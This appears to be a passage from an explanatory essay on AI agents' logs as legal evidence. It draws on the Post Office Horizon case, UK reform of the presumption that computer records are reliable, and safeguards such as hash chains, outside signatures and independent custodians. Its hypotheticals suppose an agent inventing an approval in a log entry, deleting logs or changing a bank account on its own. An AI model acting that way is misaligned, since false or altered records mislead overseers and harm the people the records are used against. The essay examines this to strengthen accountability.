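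About 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office in *Bates v Post Office*. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that errors in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit and delete branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu's logs of this access could not show what had happened in a particular branch, because for years they recorded when privileged staff logged on and off but not what those staff did.

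Fujitsu had many of the powers that the illustrative firm gives to its infrastructure agents. A hash chain on Fujitsu's servers would not have helped the subpostmasters much, since Fujitsu could have recomputed it. They would have been better protected if each branch had printed each day's final hash and kept the slip. A subpostmaster could then have proved that somebody had changed the accounts later, though not that a software error had put a false figure in them during the day.

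#### Reform of the presumption

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. This distinction would be hard to apply to an agent's log. The entry for a payment looks like a recording, but an agent may have generated the words "approved by finance manager" in the same entry. If the reform excluded all logs, a defendant would still face the presumption for both the payment record and those words.

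The presumption was still in place when the House of Lords debated it in March 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment to UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* would have brought back section 69. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron asks how people can contest a computer record without proper access to the system that produced it. Lord Arbuthnot, who had met the minister, expected the government to change the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of passing a new law. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for 12 June show no discussion of computer evidence.

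Section 69 would not be enough for agents' logs, because a witness could truthfully say that the harness was working properly even if somebody had changed its log afterwards. Baroness Kidron's question about access is more important, because a defendant who can compare two independent records doesn't have to find the fault in the software first.

The same debate showed that a supplier's control of records can matter for a long time. The Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, the system some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish said that the Post Office claimed to have no information about Capture when it was first raised, so campaigners had to piece together how it worked from people who came forward. The defendant in one Capture case has died, and her elderly husband is still waiting for the outcome.

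### What each safeguard adds to a case

In the supplier's lawsuit, the firm could use several kinds of support for its log:

| Safeguard | What it adds | What the supplier can still contest |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | An expert can check that the entries fit the final hash, and find where they don't | Whether the firm rewrote the log and recomputed the chain |
| Outside witness's signature | Evidence that the log existed in this form by a certain time | Whether the witness is independent, and what happened before it signed |
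| Independent custodian | A full copy that the firm could not change, and a person who can testify about its storage | Whether the firm sent everything, and whether the entries were true when it sent them |

The witness's signature helps most if it predates the dispute. Suppose the witness signed a checkpoint on the evening of the payment, and the checkpoint covers the entry about the supplier's email. The firm can then show that it did not invent the entry months later, after the supplier complained. The supplier could still argue that the agent invented it that afternoon, and the firm would need the email provider's records to respond. The witness should also bring its own stored copy of the checkpoint, in case the supplier argues that somebody forged the signature.

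The custodian adds the most, because its copy can replace a log that the firm's agents have deleted. Under Rule 37(e), the court then doesn't need to decide whether an agent can intend anything, because the records are available from another source. But the supplier's lawyer can also subpoena that copy. If it shows that the agent changed the bank account before the email arrived, it will be the best evidence against the firm.
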